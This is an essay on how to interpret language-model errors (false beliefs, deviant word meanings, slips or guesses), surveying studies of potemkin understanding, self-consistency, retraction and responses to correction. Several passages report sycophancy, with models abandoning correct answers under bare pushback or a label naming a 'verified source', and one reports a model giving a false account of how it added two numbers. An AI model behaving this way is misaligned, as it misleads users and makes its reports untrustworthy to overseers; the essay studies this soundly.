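Cappelen and Dever think radical interpretation could fail to produce any translation, although a follower of Davidson might reply that it will always produce one. They argue that we might recognize that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. They add that an AI system might lack the beliefs and desires that radical interpretation requires, though they hold that ChatGPT has both.

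Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest "bridging", which means finding a content of ours that does a similar job. "I am in pain" reports a pain rather than expressing it, as "ouch" does, but it conveys much of what a listener needs. They also suggest "integration", which means adopting the system's category as our own. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but we would learn no more from this than from seeing the light flash. It would be better to let "gloobish" refer to the feature itself, much as a patient's word "arthritis" refers to a disease that his doctors understand better than he does. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we could always do this, because deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything in that sense.

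Alien contents shouldn't be used to excuse every false output. If a system has found a new category, its odd classifications should help to predict something. Suppose the people it labels "high risk" don't fall ill more often than others, but do share some other outcome that doctors hadn't linked to them. That would be reason to suspect that the system was using "high risk" with a different meaning. If the label predicted nothing, it would be more reasonable to say that the system was wrong about Lucie.

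## What if a model defines a word correctly and then misapplies it?

If a speaker uses a word in their own sense, most of their uses of it should fit that sense. Some errors by language models don't fit any one sense. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

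A person might think that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of the standard 5, 7 and 5. She would define the word wrongly, write haikus with a syllable too many and reject other people's correct ones. We might say that she has a false belief about haikus, or that she means a slightly different kind of poem by the word, but either interpretation fits everything she does. By contrast, Mancoridis and colleagues call GPT-4o's mixture of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give".

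### Why we trust a person's definition

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that takes any relevant piece of text and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. We can call the correct interpretation *c*. For a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, *c* returns 0, but the woman's interpretation in the example returns 1.

There are vastly many such functions, but people adopt only a few of them. An examiner can therefore test whether someone has understood a concept with a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call these a keystone set, which is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

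if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone, a test of whether someone understands a concept. If someone can define a haiku, we expect them to recognize one. But a model might misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, so it could pass the test and still misapply the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

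*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. This is true, so a definition alone isn't a keystone in the strict sense. Mancoridis and colleagues did check what happens if a model must also classify several examples correctly before it counts as having passed, and its later answers improved only modestly. That makes the result less dependent on definitions, but showing that people would do better requires testing people, which they didn't do. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked those examples for that purpose.

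### What the study measured

The study covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept and then had to apply it by classifying examples as valid or invalid, generating new examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. Where a model had defined the concept correctly, its failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The figure for classifying is twice the actual error rate, because a model that tossed a coin would be wrong half the time and Mancoridis and colleagues wanted chance to score 1. The models really misclassified about 28 percent of the examples. (The LessWrong post halves the other two figures as well, but those were never doubled.)

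Some of the tasks were hard even for someone who understands the concept well. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To generate an example, a model might have to fill a three-by-three payoff table with all different numbers so that it had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Many economics students would need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18 and 27 percent of those on psychological biases.

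A model can also misclassify an example because it has a false belief about the person described, even if it understands the concept. For the psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, by whether the writer showed a given bias. The right answer was the majority view of three experts. A model that knows what catastrophizing is can still misjudge a stranger's state of mind, just as a doctor who knows what arthritis is can misdiagnose a patient.

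### Does the model agree with itself?

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on experts' labels. They asked nine models for valid and invalid examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each of its examples was valid. If a model has an unusual but consistent interpretation of a concept, it should accept the examples it gave as valid and reject the others.

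Overall, a model's answers contradicted each other in 11 percent of cases (0.22 on the doubled scale). The table compares this with the other failures for the seven models that took both tests. All figures are undoubled percentages.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Failed to generate | Failed to edit | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
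| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about equally often when classifying and generating examples, but GPT-4o contradicted itself in a third of cases and R1 almost never did. So models with similar error rates can make different kinds of error. Because R1 is consistent, it may be using some words with deviant meanings, for example by counting more remarks as catastrophizing than psychologists do. But a model can also be consistent because it writes only obvious examples, in which case its consistency is little evidence of how it would treat a difficult one.

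At the other extreme, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with its own game theory examples 52 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. These answers would give an interpreter almost no evidence of what it meant by "Pareto optimal."

This is a problem for the formal framework, which treats an interpretation as a function that gives each text a single value. If a model offers a poem as an example of a haiku and then denies that it is one, no function matches both responses. But the definition of potemkin understanding assumes that the model has an interpretation, which differs from the correct one. That assumption fits R1 better than it fits GPT-4o.

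### What each kind of error predicts

The different explanations of a misapplied word predict different patterns of answers.

| Explanation | The model's definition | Examples it writes | Its later judgment of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the concept | Wrong | Wrong in a matching way | Accepts them |
| Deviant meaning | Fits the model's own usage | Wrong only by the public standard | Accepts them |
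| Slip | Right | Sometimes wrong | Rejects the wrong ones |
| No single concept | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Varies with the task |

A deviant meaning is a poor explanation of the rhyme error. GPT-4o defined "ABAB" as a scheme in which the first and third lines rhyme, so an interpreter who thinks it uses "ABAB" for a looser pattern must also give "rhyme" a looser meaning. The model's denial that "out" rhymes with "soft" is evidence against that looser meaning, and also against a false belief about which words rhyme.

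The remaining explanations are a slip or the absence of any single concept. Davidson's interpreter looks for a reading on which the speaker's attitudes mostly fit together. Here the model's definition fits with its judgment about rhyme, so it is simplest to accept both and treat the word "soft" as a slip. Burge's interpreter would reach a similar conclusion, but because "ABAB" can have its public meaning in the model's use even if the model understands it only partly. Inconsistency is then a problem only for an interpreter who looks for the meaning in the model's own usage.

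A slip is a less convincing explanation when a model contradicts itself as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in game theory. The model might still have had a single concept of Pareto optimality and made frequent mistakes in comparing payoffs. To decide, we would need to know whether its errors disappeared when the calculations were easy.

### Do newer models still do this?

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a broader version of the self-agreement test, covering 491 concepts, on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had meant to be valid and 0.67 when judging those they had meant to be invalid. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described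 the six-yard line in a soccer stadium and listed some of its attributes, such as being clearly marked, then denied that the line had all of them.

They also repeated 200 of these tests five times each. On average, 92 percent of a test's runs gave its most common result, and disagreements were only slightly less stable than agreements. So the contradictions weren't mostly random. This fits the view that a model applies a concept one way when it writes and another when it judges, but it doesn't rule out slips, because the same prompt can trigger the same slip repeatedly.

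Consistency doesn't make a model right either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models also tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes on a list that doctors had checked. The pattern held between models but not within them, so a model's consistency about a particular concept didn't help predict its mistakes about that concept. A general tendency to approve whatever it reads could also make a model look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from actual consistency.

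Producing a good definition doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize one, either. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, together with falsified versions. For example, they falsified the definition of "hyperparameter" by leaving out the words "of a neural network". Most of the models caught the falsified definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Only Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient instead. A general habit of finding fault explains the mistaken rejections better than thousands of separate false beliefs about software terms.

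### When the definition is a program

A definition in words leaves some room for reinterpretation, since the words in it may have unusual meanings too. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) removed most of it by asking models to write their definitions as computer programs. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to state the rule as a program, classify new pairs, create a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

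On 400 well-known puzzles, the models produced the right grid for 63 to 89 percent in the standard test, but passed all five new tasks for only 21 to 58 percent. Part of that drop is expected, because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. Beger and colleagues also made a more useful comparison, between a model's program and its other answers on the same puzzle. When the program solved the puzzle's original examples but the model gave a wrong answer elsewhere on that puzzle, the program's output matched the wrong answer in only 21 percent of cases.

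A correct program will disagree with any wrong answer, so disagreement alone isn't surprising. In the 21 percent, though, the model's wrong answer matched its program, so the program must have contained a mistake that the original examples didn't reveal. These cases resemble the woman who writes haikus to her own mistaken definition. In the rest, the model's wrong answer contradicted the rule it had written down.

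Even so, the model may not have held conflicting views at once. Each task took place in a new conversation, and more than one rule can fit the same few grids, much as both addition and quus fit a finite list of sums. The model might have settled on one rule when it wrote the program and another when it classified the new pairs, while interpreting the grids consistently within each conversation.

To see how much changing the task matters, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given five different tasks once each, and in 20.2 percent when given a single task five times. We would expect a much larger difference if each task drew on a separate concept. Without the task of creating a new pair, the rates were almost the same (15.0 and 14.4 percent). Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore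 look like occasional slips, although choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed makes that result more likely.

### Understanding spread over several mechanisms

So far the choice has been between saying that a model has a concept but slips in applying it and saying that it has no single concept. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that we should not expect one seat of understanding behind everything a model does with a word. They compare a model to a jury that changes every day. Each new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude rules, but on the last day the jury has to deliver one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms contribute to a model's next word and can support, duplicate or overrule one another.

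For example, when a Claude model adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 while another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. If a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the ten. That method is correct, but the model didn't use it.

A teacher who finds a pupil using a crude shortcut has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands. Queloz and Beckmann warn against drawing the same conclusion about models, and call this inference the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". A shortcut can also be part of a reliable method. For example, a rough estimate of the sum would be a bad way to add by itself, but combined with the last digit it gives the right answer.

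They therefore think "potemkin" is the wrong word for GPT-4o's failure with the rhyme, since there is something behind the facade. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and identify the mistake. Its answers don't show whether the mechanisms needed to write the poem were missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining a model's internal workings. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent. This is strong evidence of a performance failure, even though the models had almost never answered correctly before.

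*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) is more pessimistic about similar failures, which it attributes to the way language models learn and represent symbols. It treats explaining and doing as separate, uncoordinated pathways in a model. If this explanation were complete, helping a model to use what it can already explain should achieve little. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports some evidence on this. A Llama model correctly identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5 percent of questions that required it to apply this to their behavior. Various interventions partly closed the gap, though it remains unclear how much of the necessary knowledge the model already had.

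Hidden mechanisms could be used to excuse every failure. Queloz and Beckmann limit this risk by holding that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if it has a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism correctly, and the mechanism controls the output. By this standard, GPT-4o didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", whatever it could explain before or afterwards. So Queloz and Beckmann agree with Mancoridis and colleagues about that line of the poem, but disagree about what it implies for the model's general grasp of rhyme schemes.

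Their account also suggests how to investigate the chatbot that defines arthritis as a disease of the joints and then diagnoses it in a thigh muscle. In one experiment they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and a headache. Told to ask about one more symptom, it chose visual disturbances. Researchers found that the model had internally represented preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When they suppressed this representation, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis.

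In the thigh case, researchers could check whether the diagnosis depends on the representations the model uses to define arthritis, or on a direct link between "thigh" and "arthritis". If suppressing that link produced a sensible answer about a muscle strain, the error would look like a slip. Finding the link wouldn't be enough to show this, because it might also help the model recognize real arthritis of the hip.

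## Does accepting correction show which kind of error it was?

Suppose the man with the sore thigh sees a doctor, then tells the chatbot that muscles can't get arthritis. If the model replies, "I was wrong about arthritis," it takes back a claim about the disease and, like Burge's patient, treats the medical meaning of the word as the standard for its own use. That would be evidence of a false belief. If it replies, "I was using the word more widely, for any lasting ache," it keeps its claim and changes only the wording, which suggests a deviant meaning. If it replies, "Of course, I misspoke," it describes the error as a slip.

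People don't always report their errors accurately. Someone who thought that muscles get arthritis may say he misspoke because that is less embarrassing, so a listener also pays attention to what he says and does next. A model's apology is even weaker evidence. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 percent of its replies with a concession such as "I apologize", but gave up only about 20 percent of its right answers.

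### Agreeing with true and false corrections alike

A model's acceptance of a correction is weak evidence of which kind of error it made if it would have accepted a false correction just as readily. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, therefore makes this test unreliable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, all now old, changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

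In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw the answers of six simulated peers, who gave no reasons. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its right answers. When all six gave the right answer, it corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones. The corrections alone would give the misleading impression that this model was open to learning. Under the same conditions, Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4 percent of its right answers and corrected only 5 percent of its wrong ones.

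Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared the effects of user pressure and evidence on four small models. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?", the models gave up between 17 and 74 percent of their right answers, averaged over four sets of questions. When a reference note supported the right answer, they corrected between 54 and 64 percent of their wrong ones. That correction rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

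Training a model to resist pressure doesn't necessarily make the test work. After Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, the rate at which it gave up right answers on a fact-checking task fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected errors in response to evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Such a model may reject a true correction because it has learned to reject corrections. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for giving the same score to a model that resists empty pressure and one that ignores good reasons.

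### What a bare challenge can bring out

The question "Are you sure?" contains no information about the right answer. If a model corrects itself after being asked only that, it must already have had what it needed to find the answer, so the error was probably a slip.

Lee measured how often this happens and found that it depends on how much the model is allowed to write before answering again. The table gives results on four-option general-knowledge and academic questions.

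| Model | Longest reply allowed (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (percent) | Wrong answers corrected (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 |

Luck can't explain all of the Qwen models' corrections. A model that replaced every wrong answer with another option at random would be right only a third of the time.

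A rise in accuracy after a challenge isn't enough to show good judgment, however. If a model is right on a share *a* of the questions at first, then abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

If *c* is 30 percent and *k* is 20 percent, challenges raise the model's accuracy when it started with fewer than 60 percent of its answers right and lower it when it started with more. The same values of *c* and *k* can therefore look like self-correction on a hard test and sycophancy on an easy one.

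Bare challenges worked much less well in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), which used questions that offered no options and asked for brief answers. Qwen2.5-7B was still wrong on 81 questions after Tran had asked them twice. Asking up to three more times corrected two of these answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. But when the user supplied a wrong answer, models often switched to that. In two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually copied the user's words exactly when they switched to the right answer. Accepting a correction that contains the answer therefore shows that a model will adopt an answer it is given, but not whether it already knew the right one.

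Seeing whether the model checks its work would be better still. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven leading models, with and without a line of pushback from the user. The replays without pushback were needed because models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected. Six of the models also had to follow a short program that repeatedly updates two counters and say whether one counter ended above a threshold.

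When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion that the other answer was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. It often redid the calculation, and usually reached the correct answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and mostly switched without showing any calculation. Sonnet's corrections are good evidence that its errors were slips, but Haiku's switches are little evidence of why it was wrong.

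Huang and Zhang also found that models differ in which kind of pushback moves them more. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 points when the user gave an opposing opinion and by only 5 after a mild challenge. Haiku's moved by 13 points after an opposing opinion and 22 after a mild challenge. A model may therefore pass a test with one kind of pushback and fail it with another.

### Taking back an answer unasked

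A model can correct itself without being challenged. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, in which a model immediately acknowledges, unprompted, that the answer it just gave is wrong.

Yang and Jia needed errors that the model could recognize, so they started with questions that models often get wrong. Some asked for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others named a celebrity's parent and asked for a child. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, they asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies conflicted with the original question, for instance if it gave her birthplace as Chicago. For comparison, they added right answers that the model could confirm in the same way.

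They then presented each question and answer to the model as the start of its own reply and let it continue. Another model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 77 of 80 examples.

Three small models retracted only 11 to 26 percent of their wrong answers on the birthplace questions and 1.5 to 15 percent on the celebrity questions. A larger Llama model retracted 53 percent on the birthplace questions. The models had the facts they needed, so these errors count as performance failures. A model's failure to retract an answer is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the relevant facts.

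To explain the low rates, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to other general-knowledge questions. The probes were poor at telling right from wrong among the new answers but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia interpret the probe's score as the model's momentary belief about its answer. On this view, the models mostly failed to retract because they believed their wrong answers while writing them, despite having knowledge that contradicted them. Measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

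Yang and Jia next pushed the activations at the end of the answer toward the pattern typical of either wrong or right answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions, with the last column calculated from the rates they report.

| Change to the activations | Wrong answers retracted (percent) | Right answers retracted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 3 |
| Toward "wrong" | 93 | 87 |
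| Toward "right" | 1 | 0 |

The change clearly affects whether the model keeps its answer. It doesn't help the model tell which answers it should retract, since Llama retracted right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Without the push toward "wrong", Llama stopped right after the name in 74 percent of cases, but with the push it almost never did. It usually added something, such as the person's birthplace, which could reveal the conflict. Adding the word "is" after the name raised the retraction rate for wrong answers from 26 to 57 percent on the birthplace questions, but made no real difference on the celebrity ones. The push also changed the information the model drew from the name as it continued, and this mattered more than how strongly it attended to the name.

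Further training worked better than pushing every answer in the same direction. After learning to say whether its answers were correct, Llama retracted 85 percent of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions, and 78 percent of its retractions were justified. The original probes also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones more accurately, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording of its replies.

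It is less certain that the probe measures belief, since it could instead measure the model's readiness to stick with an answer. Tran found some support for this alternative in Qwen2.5-7B, where a similar probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The result didn't hold up on new questions for four other models, so it is only a reason for caution.

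If Yang and Jia are right, an error can be both a performance failure and, briefly, a false belief. Carla, the student who knew that Canberra was the capital but wrote "Sydney" in a hurry, may have taken Sydney to be the capital as she wrote it. She would say she had misspoken only after something made her check. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often take back answers as they work, so the low retraction rates they found shouldn't be applied to those models.

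### A controlled correction test

A better test would compare how the same model responds to true and false corrections, and separate corrections about the disease from corrections about the word. Suppose a model wrongly says that the man has arthritis in his thigh muscle, and correctly says that people can get arthritis in the hip. The man has osteoarthritis, a common joint disease, in his knuckles. He could offer four corrections, each in a separate copy of the conversation.

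| | True correction | False correction |
|---|---|---|
| About the disease | "The disease in my knuckles can't occur in a muscle." | "The disease in my knuckles can't occur in a hip." |
| About the word | "Doctors use 'arthritis' only for diseases of the joints." | "Doctors use 'arthritis' only for diseases of the hands." |

The corrections about the disease avoid the word "arthritis", so the model can't treat them as instructions about language. Before and after each correction, researchers would ask what is wrong with the thigh and how to treat it. They would support true and false corrections with equally detailed reasons, because even bad reasons can be persuasive. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models that could see their own correct reasoning almost never switched to a wrong answer when a note stated it without explanation, but about a fifth of their answers ended up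 wrong when the note included a false rationale.

Each conversation also needs a matching version without the correction, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment, and the model should be allowed to reason. Its original answer should be visible in every version. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models changed their answers 17 percent of the time when their first answer was visible and 33 percent when it was hidden.

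The different kinds of error would produce different patterns.

| Pattern of results | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model rejects the false corrections. The true one about the disease makes it withdraw its diagnosis and change the treatment. | False belief |
| The model agrees with the true correction about the disease but sees no conflict with its diagnosis. The one about the word makes it rename the ailment and keep the same treatment. | Deviant meaning |
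| The model withdraws its diagnosis after a bare "Are you sure?", and its advice already suited a sore muscle. | Slip |
| The model accepts true and false corrections about equally often. | Sycophancy, with the kind of error unknown |
| The model rejects nearly all corrections. | Stubbornness, with the kind of error unknown |

A model might also be wrong about both the disease and the word, in which case it would need both true corrections. A guess would be harder to recognize, because a model with no settled view could adopt the true correction just as a model with a false belief would. Researchers would have to check beforehand whether the model gave the same diagnosis each time.

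Nobody seems to have run the part of this test that concerns usage. The nearest evidence comes from translation. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models new meanings for familiar Mandarin words, such as "apple" for a word that means "programmer", and asked for English translations. The models used the new meaning in 75 percent of responses, and in 60 percent even when told to ignore any new rule. Following a supplied dictionary is sensible in a translation task unless the user has said to ignore it. A model that adopts supplied meanings this readily could accept all four corrections without having meant anything unusual by "arthritis".

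Researchers should also vary the source of the correction, attributing the same sentence to the man himself, his doctor or a medical reference work. A sensible model would give more weight to the doctor, but it should still accept more true corrections than false ones from each source. If attributing corrections to a doctor raised the acceptance of true ones from 60 to 90 percent and of false ones from 10 to 40 percent, the model would be responding to the attribution without getting better at recognizing mistakes. A plumbing manual would be a useful control because it is an authority on plumbing but not on arthritis.

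Next, researchers should check whether the correction carries over to questions it doesn't directly answer. If the man says that muscles can't get the disease in his knuckles, they could ask whether someone with healthy joints might have it in a tendon, or have the model choose a specialist to call. A model that only repeats the correction may get these wrong.

Persistence alone would prove little, because a model may keep to a correction that it should never have accepted. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic behavior persisted 78.5 percent of the time. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also reports that, over a long conversation, models sometimes changed their stated beliefs without fully acting on them, and sometimes changed their behavior without revising their stated beliefs. This possible mismatch is a reason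 to ask the model to choose a specialist as well as to answer questions.

In a new conversation, the correction is no longer in the context and the weights haven't changed, so an error that comes from the weights should return. If it does, that wouldn't show that the model had only pretended to accept the correction.

### Is yielding the same as deferring?

A model that passed this test might still not be deferring to a linguistic community, in the sense of treating the community's usage as a standard. A model that changes its answer when a user corrects it may only be producing the kind of reply that earned high ratings in training. Retraining a model to use "arthritis" correctly doesn't show that it accepts correction either, because developers change its weights directly, much as surgery changes a patient's brain.

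This objection is right about yielding itself, but how a speaker acquired a habit doesn't determine what the habit is. Children also learn to use words through approval and correction, and many of them later defer to dictionaries. A better question is whether the model follows the user's usage or the community's when the two disagree. If the man insists that doctors apply "arthritis" to muscles, a sycophantic model will agree with him, while a model that defers to medical usage should tell him that doctors don't.

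Some evidence suggests that models treat users and outside sources differently. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to general-knowledge questions saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of eight models changed 45 to 88 percent of the answers they had gotten right without the note. Most models were less swayed when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

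Kumar and Chopra then looked for the activation patterns associated with each kind of endorsement. Removing the source pattern from Qwen3.5 reduced its agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Results were similar in two other models. Trusting a source is therefore not just another form of pleasing the user, at least in these models.

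The models' trust in a mere label may seem gullible, but it could still count as deference, because people who defer can be misled too. Davidson was deferring to a doctor when he believed one who wrongly told him that he had gout. Kumar and Chopra's questions were about facts, so their results don't show whether models would treat a medical source as the authority on what "arthritis" means.

Burge treats a speaker's acceptance of correction only as evidence of what the speaker already meant. A sycophantic model could therefore mean arthritis by "arthritis" even though its agreement with a user's correction would be no evidence that it did.

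## How would one decide a particular case, and is there always an answer?

An interpreter who can't trust a model's response to correction can still use other tests. The table lists the behavior to expect from each kind of error, using the example of the chatbot that diagnosed arthritis in a man's thigh muscle.

| Test | False belief | Deviant meaning | Slip | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Same diagnosis | Same diagnosis where it uses the word "arthritis" | Often the right answer | Often a different answer |
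| Ask again in new chats | Same diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Mixed, unless the prompt triggers the slip every time | Scattered answers, or a stock one |
| Ask for a definition | Allows for muscles | Allows for muscles | Joints only | Vague or changeable about muscles |
| Ask what follows | Treats the muscle like a diseased joint | Treats it as a lasting ache | Ignores the diagnosis | Few firm conclusions |
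| Supply the medical definition of the word | Withdraws the diagnosis | Renames the ailment | May remember the right answer | Adopts whatever fits the definition |
| Supply evidence about the disease without using the word | Withdraws the diagnosis | Agrees and sees no conflict | Agrees, having known it already | Adopts it, as it might adopt the opposite |
| Say that the diagnosis is wrong | Takes back the claim, given a good reason | Takes back only the word | Takes back the claim at once | Switches to another answer |

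These are only tendencies, so one surprising result shouldn't decide a case. Repeating the question helps separate slips and guesses from the other errors, but neither a stable answer nor a definition can separate a false belief from a deviant meaning. That requires questions about the disease that don't use its name, such as whether the condition in the man's knuckles could also occur in his thigh.

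### What a successful repair shows

Some of these tests also fix the error, and the fix that works is evidence of what was wrong. Unless it works by luck, a fix either gives the model something it lacked or removes something that interfered. Doctors reason similarly when a patient recovers after taking a drug that works against only one disease.

If the model corrects itself when given more time to reason, or when asked only "Are you sure?", the error was probably a slip, because neither prompt adds medical information. If it corrects itself only after reading that muscles can't get the disease, it either lacked that fact or believed the opposite. If a note about how doctors use the word is enough, and the model's advice about the muscle stays the same, the error was probably about the word's meaning.

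The experiments by Calderon and colleagues, in which reasoning recovered stored facts much more often than missing ones, suggest how strong this evidence can be. Suppose reasoning recovers 50 percent of stored facts and 10 percent of missing ones. If an interpreter starts with even odds that a model has stored a fact, a successful repair through reasoning would raise the probability to 83 percent, while a failed one would lower it only to 36 percent.

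Each repair should contain only one kind of help. A sentence such as "arthritis affects only the joints" is unsuitable because it is about both the disease and the word. Researchers should also compare each repair with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because any change in the text can change an answer.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine several uncertain pieces of evidence. For each explanation, an interpreter multiplies its starting probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent:

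*P*(kind | evidence) = *P*(kind) × *P*(evidence | kind) / Σ*<sub>k</sub>* *P*(*k*) × *P*(evidence | *k*),

where *k* runs over all the kinds of error that the interpreter is considering.

Suppose the interpreter of the thigh case initially considers a false belief, a deviant meaning and a slip equally likely. The example omits guesses for brevity. The model repeats its diagnosis in new chats and draws conclusions that fit it. When corrected, it withdraws the diagnosis itself, not just the word. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

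| Observation | False belief | Deviant meaning | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the diagnosis | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Uses it consistently in inference | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Withdraws the diagnosis, not just the word | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.024 |
| Final probability | 74% | 21% | 5% |

The repetition and the consistent conclusions make a slip unlikely, but they don't help to choose between a false belief and a deviant meaning. Only the response to correction does, and it favors a false belief by 3.5 to 1. An interpreter who initially thought a deviant meaning four times as likely as a false belief would still think it slightly more likely afterward. The answer therefore depends on the starting odds, which have to come from other evidence, such as how often the training text uses "arthritis" loosely.

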